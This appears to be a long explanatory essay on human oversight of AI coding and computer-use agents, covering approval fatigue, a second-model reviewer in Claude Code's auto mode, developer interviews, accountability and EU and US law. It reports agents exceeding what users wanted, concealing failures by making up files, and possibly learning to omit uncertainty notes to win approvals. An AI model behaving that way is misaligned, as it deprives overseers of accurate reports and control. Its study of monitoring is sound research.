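Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%.

Neither figure shows that people had stopped reading. Anthropic points out that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful reviewer would approve too. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on it, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

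An approval rate also hardly changes when attention drops. If p is the share of actions that are wrong, d the chance that the person notices a wrong one, and f the chance that she rejects a sound one, the share of requests she approves is

(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − d)

Suppose 2% of the agent's requests are wrong and the contractor rejects 1% of the sound ones. If she notices 60% of the errors, she approves 97.8% of all requests. If she starts noticing only 30%, she approves 98.4%. Nobody would learn from this small change in her approval rate that she now misses 70% of the errors instead of 40%.

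Her lost attention affects whether the agent should ask her at all. Under the earlier rule, with a loss of $10 per error and a cost of $0.10 per interruption, a question is worth $0.12 when she notices 60% of errors and $0.06 when she notices 30%, so the agent should ask in the first case but not the second. The rule is also applied to each question separately. If needless questions make her less attentive to later ones, the rule underestimates the harm they do.

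Researchers can measure attention only if they know which actions are wrong. Anthropic used a research company to recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which the system never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

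This is better evidence of approval fatigue than the approval rate, but it has weaknesses. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where losing a file would not have mattered to them, so they may have been more careless than at work. Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in the session.

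Some users may not have understood what they were approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents with agents and files, and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some cases involved both. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The reports cover only incidents, so they don't show how often people who turn off the prompts come to harm.

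According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have turned off at least some permission prompts, either by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands or by using the mode that skips permission checks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions by software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a preference, because it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Approving forty rows for Northgate Dental doesn't mean the contractor has asked the agent to choose her clients from now on.

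People review some requests more closely than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests a reason: in about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A plan involves decisions that users have kept for themselves, while a command usually involves decisions they have left to the agent. Rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily mean it was wrong, since the user may only have wanted to refine it.

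### What changes with experience

People also supervise Claude Code differently as they get used to it. In their first 50 sessions, they let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions, more than 40% of the time. They also interrupt it more often, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the work Claude does until it finishes, it asks a question or the user stops it.

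Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving every action and instead watch and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the rise from 5% to 9% is weak evidence that they watch closely. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

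Longer turns could account for the whole rise in interruptions per turn. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, a prompt led to about five actions when the user was a novice and twelve when the user was an expert. "Novice" and "expert" here describe knowledge of the subject rather than time spent with the tool. But if turns grow similarly with practice, interruptions fall from about 1% of actions to about 0.75%.

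Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures don't measure how many mistakes got through in turns nobody interrupted.

All of this concerns software, where developers can usually run tests and restore an earlier version of a file, so letting the agent work and checking its work afterwards is sensible. It is less sensible for a timesheet that goes straight to the client.

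### A second model as the reviewer

If people approve almost everything, a second AI model could screen the routine actions for them. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced such a system in March. In August the company made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Anthropic describes how it handles an action in Claude Code:

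1. If the action only reads a file or edits one inside the project, it goes ahead without a check.
2. For most other actions, the second model gives a quick yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the answer is no, the model examines the action again, this time reasoning step by step, and either clears it or blocks it.
4. A blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system turns to the user.

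The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. This makes it harder for the agent, or for a malicious web page, to manipulate the reviewer into approving an action. But the reviewer loses useful information. For the timesheet, it would see the request "fill in my hours" and the choice of c17 but not the calendar entry, so it couldn't tell whether the agent had found the client there or guessed. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection against manipulation.

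In Anthropic's test on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, the system wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but inferred too much from something the user had said. It might similarly treat "sort out my timesheet" as permission to submit it. Anthropic says automatic screening is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

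Few people are that careful, judging by the later experiment. The second model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved and let through only six that a tester had refused. Requiring approval from both the tester and the model would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the model alone, so the testers added almost nothing. However, the danger in these commands was evident from the commands themselves, whereas the contractor knows who attended the design review, which the second model can't infer from a client code.

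With screening, the person no longer sees most routine requests. She may also never hear about a blocked action if the agent finds another way. Suppose the agent tries to email her hours to the wrong client, the second model blocks it, and the agent then saves a draft instead. The block prevents the harm, but she doesn't learn that the agent confuses her clients. A short list of blocked attempts at the end would show her this. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly recommends that vendors show users important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent has used.

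She may also have little influence on what the reviewer allows. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed commercial agents and found that an automatic reviewer was often the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users might have little or no control over it. Claude Code, however, lets users add rules, including actions that the reviewer must never allow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies a middle course, in which people write standing rules and can have the agent ask them in specified cases. For example, she would have to write "Never submit my hours without me" only once.

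### How developers oversee agents in practice

Usage data show what people click, but not what they check by other means. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about these other checks in the summer of 2025. Twelve of the developers used coding agents every day.

Before a run, the developers gave the agent instructions and limits. Some put a lot of work into this, for example by keeping a list of things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. The developers also planned the task with the agent and split it into small parts to test separately. One developer wrote the crucial lines of code by hand when the agent's plan repeatedly failed to address the main problem.

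They rarely watched the agent during a run. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and they noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Some found that correcting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, so one of them would stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

The developers did most of their checking after the agent had done its work. They compared the old and new versions of files, ran tests or had another model judge the result. One developer read and approved every line that went into a larger system, because colleagues relied on that developer to know how it worked. Others let the agent work on prototypes with little supervision. They found it hard to understand code they hadn't written, and one spent a long time finding out how to change a font size. After each correction they had to review everything again, since the agent might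 have changed something else.

To save time, the developers took four shortcuts, which a contractor could easily take too:

| Shortcut | What the contractor might do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the plan as a record of the work | Approve the timesheet because the plan was sound | The agent may not have followed the plan |
| Treat passed tests as proof | Assume a row is right because the form accepted it | The form accepts every client on its list |
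| Skim for anything odd | Glance down the column of clients | A wrong client looks like a right one |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar matters | Accept the project codes for a new client | She is least likely to notice an error there |

One developer, who had shipped a feature in a programming language learned within the past month, had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit." Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. But if both agents pick the client with the most meetings, they will agree on Northgate Dental whether or not it is the right client.

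Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations, not laziness. People who use agents to save time can't read everything, so they have to choose what to read. But the experiments with coding agents suggest that the first two shortcuts are risky. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' reports often resembled plans the agents had abandoned, and participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most defects that the automatic checks had not detected.

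The interviews fit poorly with Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users actively monitor their agents. But the developers interviewed gave their agents small, quick tasks, which may be why they saw little reason to watch. Twelve of the 17 also worked at Microsoft, the researchers' company. The study records what people said they did and doesn't measure how many errors they missed.

### How oversight can weaken the overseer

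The developer who struggled with a font size had lost touch with the code because an agent had written it. This is part of the irony of automation that Bainbridge described in 1983. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply her point to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has six steps:

1. An agent asks for many approvals and produces more material than its user can read, so she pays less attention.
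2. Because the agent does the work, she loses situation awareness, meaning her grasp of what is happening in the task.
3. With less practice, her skills decline, and a beginner may never acquire them.
4. She is therefore least able to step in when the agent fails badly and she is needed most.
5. Her careless approvals enter the data that developers use to train and evaluate agents, where they count as successes.
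6. The agent learns to produce whatever people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Careful review becomes even less likely.

The evidence gets weaker from one end of this argument to the other:

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Less attention | Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts | Direct, with the weaknesses described above |
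| Less awareness | Research on older automation, and developers' own accounts of working with agents | Partly direct |
| Less skill | Studies of other automation and AI use, including essay writing with language models | Mostly inferred for people who oversee agents |
| Least able to step in | Follows if awareness and skill decline | Inferred |
| Approvals become training signals | Developers do train and evaluate systems with feedback from users | Inferred for careless approvals |
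| Agents learn to discourage review | People prefer chatbots that agree with them | Inferred, and labelled "potential" by the authors |

The interviews with developers are part of the evidence for the second step, and Passi co-wrote both papers. Neither paper follows the same people over months of working with agents, the obvious way to test whether their skill declines. Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers caught more silent defects than beginners, so losing skill would matter, but the finding doesn't show that using agents causes people to lose it.

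The last two steps could happen without anyone intending them. Suppose the agent fills in 100 unclear rows and gets ten wrong. If it enters the clients without comment, the contractor notices two errors and approves the other 98 rows. If it adds a note wherever it guessed, she notices nine errors and approves 91 rows. The notes reduce the wrong rows she approves from eight to one. But if the developer rewards the agent for approvals, the version without notes would score higher, and the agent would learn to stop adding them. These numbers are invented, and the effect depends on how the developer uses the data. Training on rows that someone had checked against the email would favour the notes.

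Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent might learn which failures its user is unlikely to detect. They cite tests in which agents concealed failures, for example by making up files, but those tests don't show that the agents learned to do this from users' approvals.

### Three objections and the replies

People may learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete, and designs based on today's difficulties could soon be unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply to this objection that a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, whereas people using an agent have to authorize actions across a long plan. They add that people already report losing concentration and that agents are improving too fast for anyone to catch up. The first argument is convincing about the task's difficulty, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. Claude Code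 users' shift from approving actions to interrupting the agent may be an early form of adaptation, but whether it works is unknown because Anthropic's figures don't show which errors those users catch.

Others expect tools with clearer explanations, traces and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree and propose several tools themselves, but they argue that explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that an interface can't help someone who is exhausted or doesn't know the subject. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, a better interface raised people's confidence in wrong answers, which supports the warning about trust.

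The most ambitious objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that agents flexible enough for many people with conflicting needs will inevitably fail sometimes. They also doubt that training on human preferences can replace oversight, because some of those preferences would come from tired reviewers. In the timesheet example, even an aligned agent can't bill the right client if the contractor's calendar doesn't name one. It could ask her, though, and an agent that reliably asked when it needed to would remove much of the need for her to check.

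### Making people decide first

Mitchell and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, that people record their own view before they see the agent's. This prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think at the moment of decision.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such features with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice based on the right ingredient in 75% of cases. Some participants immediately saw the advice and an explanation, sometimes with the AI's stated confidence. Others had to make a decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the advice. Another group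 worked without AI. Each participant tried two of the designs.

| Measure | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Does not apply | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient despite wrong advice. But people without AI still did much better on these questions, and nearly half of those with a forcing design still followed the AI. Across all questions, the forcing designs made almost no difference to accuracy, so people must have given fewer correct answers when the AI was right (by a rough calculation, 67% with the forcing designs and 72% with immediate advice). This trade-off is worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than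 rejecting a right one, as with a payment.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the most effective designs least. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They were also slightly less willing to use them frequently (3.62 compared with 3.78), but this difference was not statistically significant. The clearer finding is that people who liked or trusted the system less tended to do better when its advice was wrong. A company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction might therefore remove a feature that prevents errors.

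People who enjoy demanding thought improved more than others at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement, but both groups got better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

The contractor could estimate her hours for each client before she opens the agent's draft. If she writes down 19 hours for Northgate Dental and 19 for Harbour Books, and the draft has 21 and 17, she can trace the two-hour difference to the design review. This takes a minute, whereas entering every client before seeing the agent's choices would mean doing the timesheet herself. The estimate helps even if the agent doesn't mark its guess. Nobody has tested this method on timesheets, and it depends on her remembering the week fairly well.

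### Batches, planted errors and breaks

If the contractor reviews the whole week's rows in one batch, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, she answers one question instead of fifteen. But larger batches take longer to read, which is why the developers in the interviews preferred small pieces. The best size is probably the largest that a person will still read properly. The agent should also highlight what has changed since the last review, so she doesn't have to reread the whole batch after each correction. No batch should contain an action that has already taken effect, such as an email the agent has sent.

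A company can measure its reviewers' attention by planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many they find. Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command was a test of this kind. This gives an estimate of d, which the approval rate can't provide. One person produces too little data for a precise estimate. If the contractor finds six out of ten planted errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, with 95% confidence. A company could pool its reviewers' results to get a larger sample, and finding 60 out of 100 would narrow the range to about 50% to 70%.

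Planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a test that uses misspellings shows only how well reviewers catch misspellings. The system must also remove the planted errors before anything goes out. If one put the wrong client on an invoice, it would cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers might then reject correct work to protect their scores, so the company should count false rejections too.

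Breaks and shorter shifts are meant to restore attention. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests they might help, but only if fatigue caused the fall and rest reverses it. The experiment didn't test either condition. Breaks and shorter shifts would also do little for the many testers who approved the dangerous command early on.

Rotation can mean handing the review to a fresh person or alternating between tasks. A colleague who took over from the contractor would be more rested, but wouldn't know who attended the design review. It would be better for the contractor to alternate between checking the agent's timesheets and filling one in by hand, perhaps once a month. This would keep her in practice, and comparing her version with the agent's could reveal errors she had stopped noticing.

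None of these measures helps much if an employer rewards people for the number of approvals they complete. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want organizations to drop such targets and to keep anyone who benefits from an approval out of the reviewer's role. A contractor who works alone can't separate the roles, because she reviews her own timesheet and gets paid more if the agent rounds her hours up.

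## Who is accountable for what the agent did

Suppose the agent enters the contractor's two-hour design review for Harbour Books under Northgate Dental, and the timesheet is sent. At her rate of $60 an hour, Northgate pays $120 for work done for another client, and its bookkeeper notices a month later. The contractor says the agent chose the client. The agent's provider says it tells users to check the results, and the site's owner says the form stored exactly what it received. All of them may be right, because "Who is responsible?" can mean who caused the outcome, who could have prevented it, or who must answer for it.

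### Cause, power and answerability

Several people usually contribute to an agent's mistake. The agent chose c17, but the contractor had written a calendar entry without a client's name, and the site's author had made the Client field required without offering "Not sure". In their survey of computer-use agents, Chen and colleagues distinguish where a failure becomes visible from where the condition that enabled it arose. This failure became visible on an invoice, but one of the conditions that enabled it may have arisen in training, if the provider rewarded the agent for finishing forms and not for asking questions.

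The same people could have prevented the mistake, some more easily than others. For this one row, the contractor could have done so most easily, since she knew who the review was for and could have changed the cell in two seconds. Economists who study law call such a person the least-cost avoider and often argue that she should bear the loss. But if the agent guesses in the same way for 10,000 contractors, the provider is the least-cost avoider for the product as a whole, because it can prevent the mistake for all of them with one change, while each contractor has to catch her own.

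Being accountable for an outcome means having to explain it, put it right and, if necessary, pay for it. People can be accountable for outcomes they didn't cause, as employers are for their employees' mistakes at work. If the contractor has promised Northgate accurate timesheets, she has to correct the invoice no matter how the wrong client got into it. She may still be able to pass some of the cost on to the provider or the site. Her confirmation matters mainly at that point, because a provider with a record of her click will argue that she accepted the entry as her own.

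### What a confirmation needs before it can shift responsibility

The click proves only that she clicked. It can make the entry hers if four conditions hold:

1. Knowledge. She can see which action she is approving, with the exact values and recipients, and which of these the agent guessed.
2. Time. She can compare the values with her own evidence before anything happens. CowPilot's agent goes ahead after five seconds unless the user stops it, which is too short for a search through her email, and her silence during those seconds is not an approval.
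3. A real alternative. She can refuse, correct the row or do the job by hand at a bearable cost. If it is 5:55 on a Friday and her only other choice is to miss a 6:00 payment deadline, her approval reveals little about whether she agrees with the client code.
4. Authority. She has the right to decide the matter. An office assistant who may press Submit but may not change client codes can only pass the mistake on.

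A person can still be responsible when a condition is missing. If the contractor had all afternoon to read a dialog that named the client, but clicked after one second, she chose not to know. If the dialog showed only the total hours, its designer kept her from seeing the client and should be responsible for any error in it. The case is harder if the dialog was clear but was her fortieth of the day. Anyone who read it would have seen the error, but a provider that has measured how rarely people read can't reasonably treat her click as proof that she checked. Anthropic, for example, knows that most of its testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

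The conditions also apply to each value separately. With one click, the contractor may have knowingly approved the 38 hours and also approved the client name in row 8, which she had no chance to see. She would then be responsible for the hours but not for the client name.

### The moral crumple zone

When these conditions are missing, people often blame the operator anyway. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame and so protects the technical system, despite having had only limited control over it.

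One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the command to close it had been sent. Early accounts blamed the operators. Similarly, a timesheet form that reports "Row added" confirms only that a command went through, not that the row has the right client.

Elish also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots had a few minutes to work out what was wrong. Public attention concentrated on the pilots, who did make mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at that altitude and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

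According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users. Providers warn them that the system makes mistakes and advise them to double-check, but users have almost no tools for doing so. A contractor who can't see where the agent guessed, and whose provider points to its warning, is in a "moral crumple zone", where the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

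Elish's term covers only misplaced blame. If the contractor could see the client and had time to look but didn't, blaming her is not misplaced. Unlike a reactor operator or an airline pilot, she also chose the agent herself and keeps the time it saves, which is a reason for her to bear some responsibility for its errors.

### Green's critique and the case for the veto

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee an algorithm. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies also make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, because they can point to a human with the last word, and easier for managers and suppliers to blame the staff who use an algorithm for any harm it causes.

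Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could go ahead. The equivalent for a timesheet agent would be for its provider to measure how often people catch a wrong client in the confirmation dialog before relying on it as a safeguard.

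A defender of confirmations can reply that even a weak check gives the person a veto and leaves a record. The veto has some value, since nobody could have refused those dangerous commands if the system had not asked. The contractor can also use it for reasons unrelated to errors, such as wanting to talk to the client first. Green can accept all this and still reject the inference that an agent too unreliable to submit timesheets by itself becomes reliable because someone can refuse them.

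A log of the contractor's confirmation would protect her in a dispute only if it also preserved the page she saw. An ordinary log contains just a name and a time, which helps the provider more than the contractor because it proves that she approved without showing what she could see.

The algorithms Green studied affect people such as benefit claimants, who can't choose another agency, whereas the contractor can stop using her agent at any time. But Northgate Dental, which pays the bill, had no say in whether she used an agent, and only she has a veto.

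### One wrong invoice in four versions

The wrong invoice could have come about in several ways. In each version below, the agent enters c17, and Northgate receives the same bill.

| What happened | What the contractor could have done | What the agent's provider could have done | What the site could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| She pressed Submit with the client in view | Looked in her email to find out whose review it was | Had the agent ask her, or mark the guess | Offered "Not sure", or shown the hours for each client before submission |
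| The site had set `toolautosubmit` | Told the agent to skip doubtful rows, and checked the sheet afterwards | Had the agent ask before it used any tool that changes data | Left out the attribute, or saved the entries as drafts |
| She had given the agent standing permission to submit every Friday | Limited the permission to weeks without doubtful rows | Offered such limits, and let the permission expire | Notified her, and held the sheet for an hour before billing |
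| The page hid the Client field | Opened the folded section, if she knew about it | Listed every value in the form in its own confirmation, visible or not | Shown the client next to the Submit button |

If the client was visible when she pressed Submit and she had time to check it, most of the responsibility is hers. The provider should share it if the agent's trace shows that it was choosing between two clients. In that case, the agent filled in c17 the same way it filled in the date, without telling her about the other client, the one thing that might have made her check. The provider could have fixed this for all its users.

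If the form was submitted automatically, she confirmed nothing. The site's author removed the confirmation step from a form where a wrong entry costs somebody money, so the site should bear most of the cost. How much the provider should have done depends on what the agent could find out beforehand. In the example in Chrome's guide *Declarative API*, the description the browser gives the agent doesn't include how the form is submitted. An agent working from such a description may be unable to tell whether the form will wait for the user's confirmation, so the safe course is to ask her first.

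Standing permission is different because the contractor knowingly gave up her check. It is fair to hold her to that choice, but only for what her instruction covered. "Submit my hours every Friday" sets when the timesheet goes out, not who pays for a meeting added to her calendar later. A human bookkeeper with the same instruction would probably have phoned her about the design review. If the provider let her choose only between "always ask" and "never ask", it also made the permission broader than she needed.

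In the version with the hidden field, the contractor pressed Submit without knowing about the wrong value. This could happen without anyone meaning harm. On a phone, for example, the site might fold the Client field into a section called "More details" and fill it with the last client used. The site's author was in the best position to prevent the mistake, followed by the provider, because an agent that reads the page's code can find fields that the person can't see. But an ordinary log of this version would look exactly like a log of the first, since both would show that the contractor's click submitted c17.

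### What a record has to hold

To tell these versions apart a month later, someone needs a record of where each important value came from, who changed it, who submitted it and what was on the contractor's screen. For the design review, it could look like this:

```text
Row 8, Client field

Value before agent    empty
Proposed              c17 (Northgate Dental), by the agent, 16:02:11
Basis                 guess; the calendar entry names no client
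Changed               no
On screen             field visible, guess not marked, 16:02:12 to 16:02:19
Permission            none on file
Submitted             by the contractor, with the Submit button, 16:02:19
Page                  saved copy, with a hash to reveal later changes
```

If the site had submitted the form automatically, the "Submitted" line would show the agent's call instead of the button. A standing permission would appear with its date and exact wording, and a folded section would appear as "field not visible". She had seven seconds between the first display and the click, which limits how carefully she could have compared fifteen rows with her calendar. No record of the screen could show whether she looked at row 8.

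Current systems produce only parts of this. On a site that uses WebMCP, the `agentInvoked` flag doesn't establish who pressed the button. The `toolactivated` and `toolcancel` events carry the tool's name, so the site can log which tool the agent used and when it had filled in the fields, but the site must save the field values itself. `toolcancel` fires both when the user cancels and when a script resets the form, so a logged cancellation doesn't prove that a person refused.

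The site has even less information if the agent clicks and types. A web page can recognize clicks that its own scripts generate, but a click that an agent sends through the browser's automation functions looks like a mouse click. Chen and colleagues note that API calls are often easier to audit than clicks. A log entry such as `addTimesheetRow, client: c17` shows what the agent did, but "click at 412, 680" is useless without a picture of the page.

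The provider has the agent's trace, but the agent wrote the explanations in it, and they may match what it planned more closely than what it did. Screenshots are better evidence, but they show the page in the agent's browser, and the contractor may have scrolled elsewhere or followed the work on her phone. Evidence of what she saw has to come from the device she was using.

Recording everything would capture other clients' names and hours from the contractor's screen, and an employer could use the timestamps to measure how fast its staff work. A reasonable compromise is to save the page only at consequential actions and delete the copy once the client can no longer dispute the bill. The contractor, the provider and the site should each receive a hash of the saved page so that none of them can alter the record unnoticed, since any of them may end up in a dispute with the others.

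### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

European law requires both oversight and logs for some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which DATUREX's *Human oversight* reprints, applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their providers must design them, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Under the fourth paragraph, in the text given by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and to stop the system.

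Other articles come close to requiring the conditions for a meaningful confirmation. Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use a high-risk system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 12 requires such systems to log events automatically, and deployers must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The Act specifies in detail what logs must contain only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must identify the people who verified each result. For other high-risk systems, a log could meet the Act's general wording without recording what the overseer saw.

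Article 14 requires that people be able to remain aware of automation bias, but not that they catch a certain share of errors. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act focuses too much on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. A court would probably struggle to establish that the contractor was unaware of a bias when she clicked.

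Her timesheet agent would probably not be a high-risk system anyway. The Act's list of stand-alone high-risk systems covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, but filling in one's own hours is not a decision about anyone's employment. An agent that used timesheets to evaluate contractors' performance could well be high-risk.

These duties do not yet apply, even to high-risk systems. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until then, courts have no reason to rule on what effective oversight under Article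 14 means.

### Decisions without real human involvement under the GDPR

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision, give their own view and demand that a human intervene.

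Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that the European data protection authorities finalized in 2018, an organization can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who clicks to approve a prepared decision after one second, from a screen that omits half the file, would hardly meet this standard.

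In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a person's credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even though the lender then decides whether to grant the loan. By the same reasoning, an agent's draft could count as the decision if staff accept nearly everything the agent prepares. That extension is untested, because the court considered a score and not a draft that someone could edit.

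Article 22 won't help with the $120 charge because it protects individuals, not companies such as Northgate Dental. One wrong charge for two hours is also unlikely to count as a significant effect. The article would matter if a staffing company's agent proposed dropping contractors whose hours looked suspicious and a manager approved every proposal.

### Contracts made by electronic agents in the United States

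US law has had rules for contracts made by software since well before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted in some form. It applies when the parties have agreed to do business electronically. It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual".

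Under Section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. If the contractor's agent orders a printer while she is asleep, she can't get out of the contract merely because she never saw the order. Under the official comments, such a program is a tool, and the person who uses it is generally responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously, and they left courts room to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

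A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent, for example by ordering from an automated shop. For such contracts, Section 14 describes an action that the person is free to refuse and that she knows, or has reason to know, will complete the transaction. This is close to requiring knowledge and a real alternative, but "reason to know" is a lower standard than knowledge, and a clearly labelled button will often meet it.

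An agent in cooperative mode doesn't fit the definition well. If the site submits the form automatically, the agent acts without review, as the definition supposes. But if the contractor confirms the submission, she has reviewed it, at least formally, and a court could treat it as her own act. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and allows any kind of evidence to prove this, so the outcome of a dispute could depend on the logs.

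Under Section 10, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent can avoid the effect of the mistake if the agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. She must promptly report the mistake, follow reasonable instructions for returning what she received, and not have benefited from it. The parties can't exclude this right by agreement. A shop can protect itself with a page where customers review an order before completing it, so the rule gives sites a reason to build the kind of confirmation that `toolautosubmit` removes.

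The drafters were thinking of a person who types 100 when she means 10. If the contractor's agent types 100 instead, a court would have to decide whether this is an error "made by the individual". It might hold that it is, because the agent is her tool, or that she accepted the risk when she chose a tool that guesses. If the site showed a review page but her agent clicked through it in half a second, the site may have given her an opportunity to correct the error even though she never saw the page. Section 10 doesn't resolve either question. Where it doesn't apply, she has to rely on the general law of mistake and on her contracts. This would be the case in most timesheet disputes, because a timesheet usually claims money under an existing contract rather than creating a new one.

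### Amazon v. Perplexity

The sites in all these cases were willing to let the agent in, but Amazon was not. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet whose agent, the Assistant, can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It alleged that the Assistant entered customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and against Amazon's terms.

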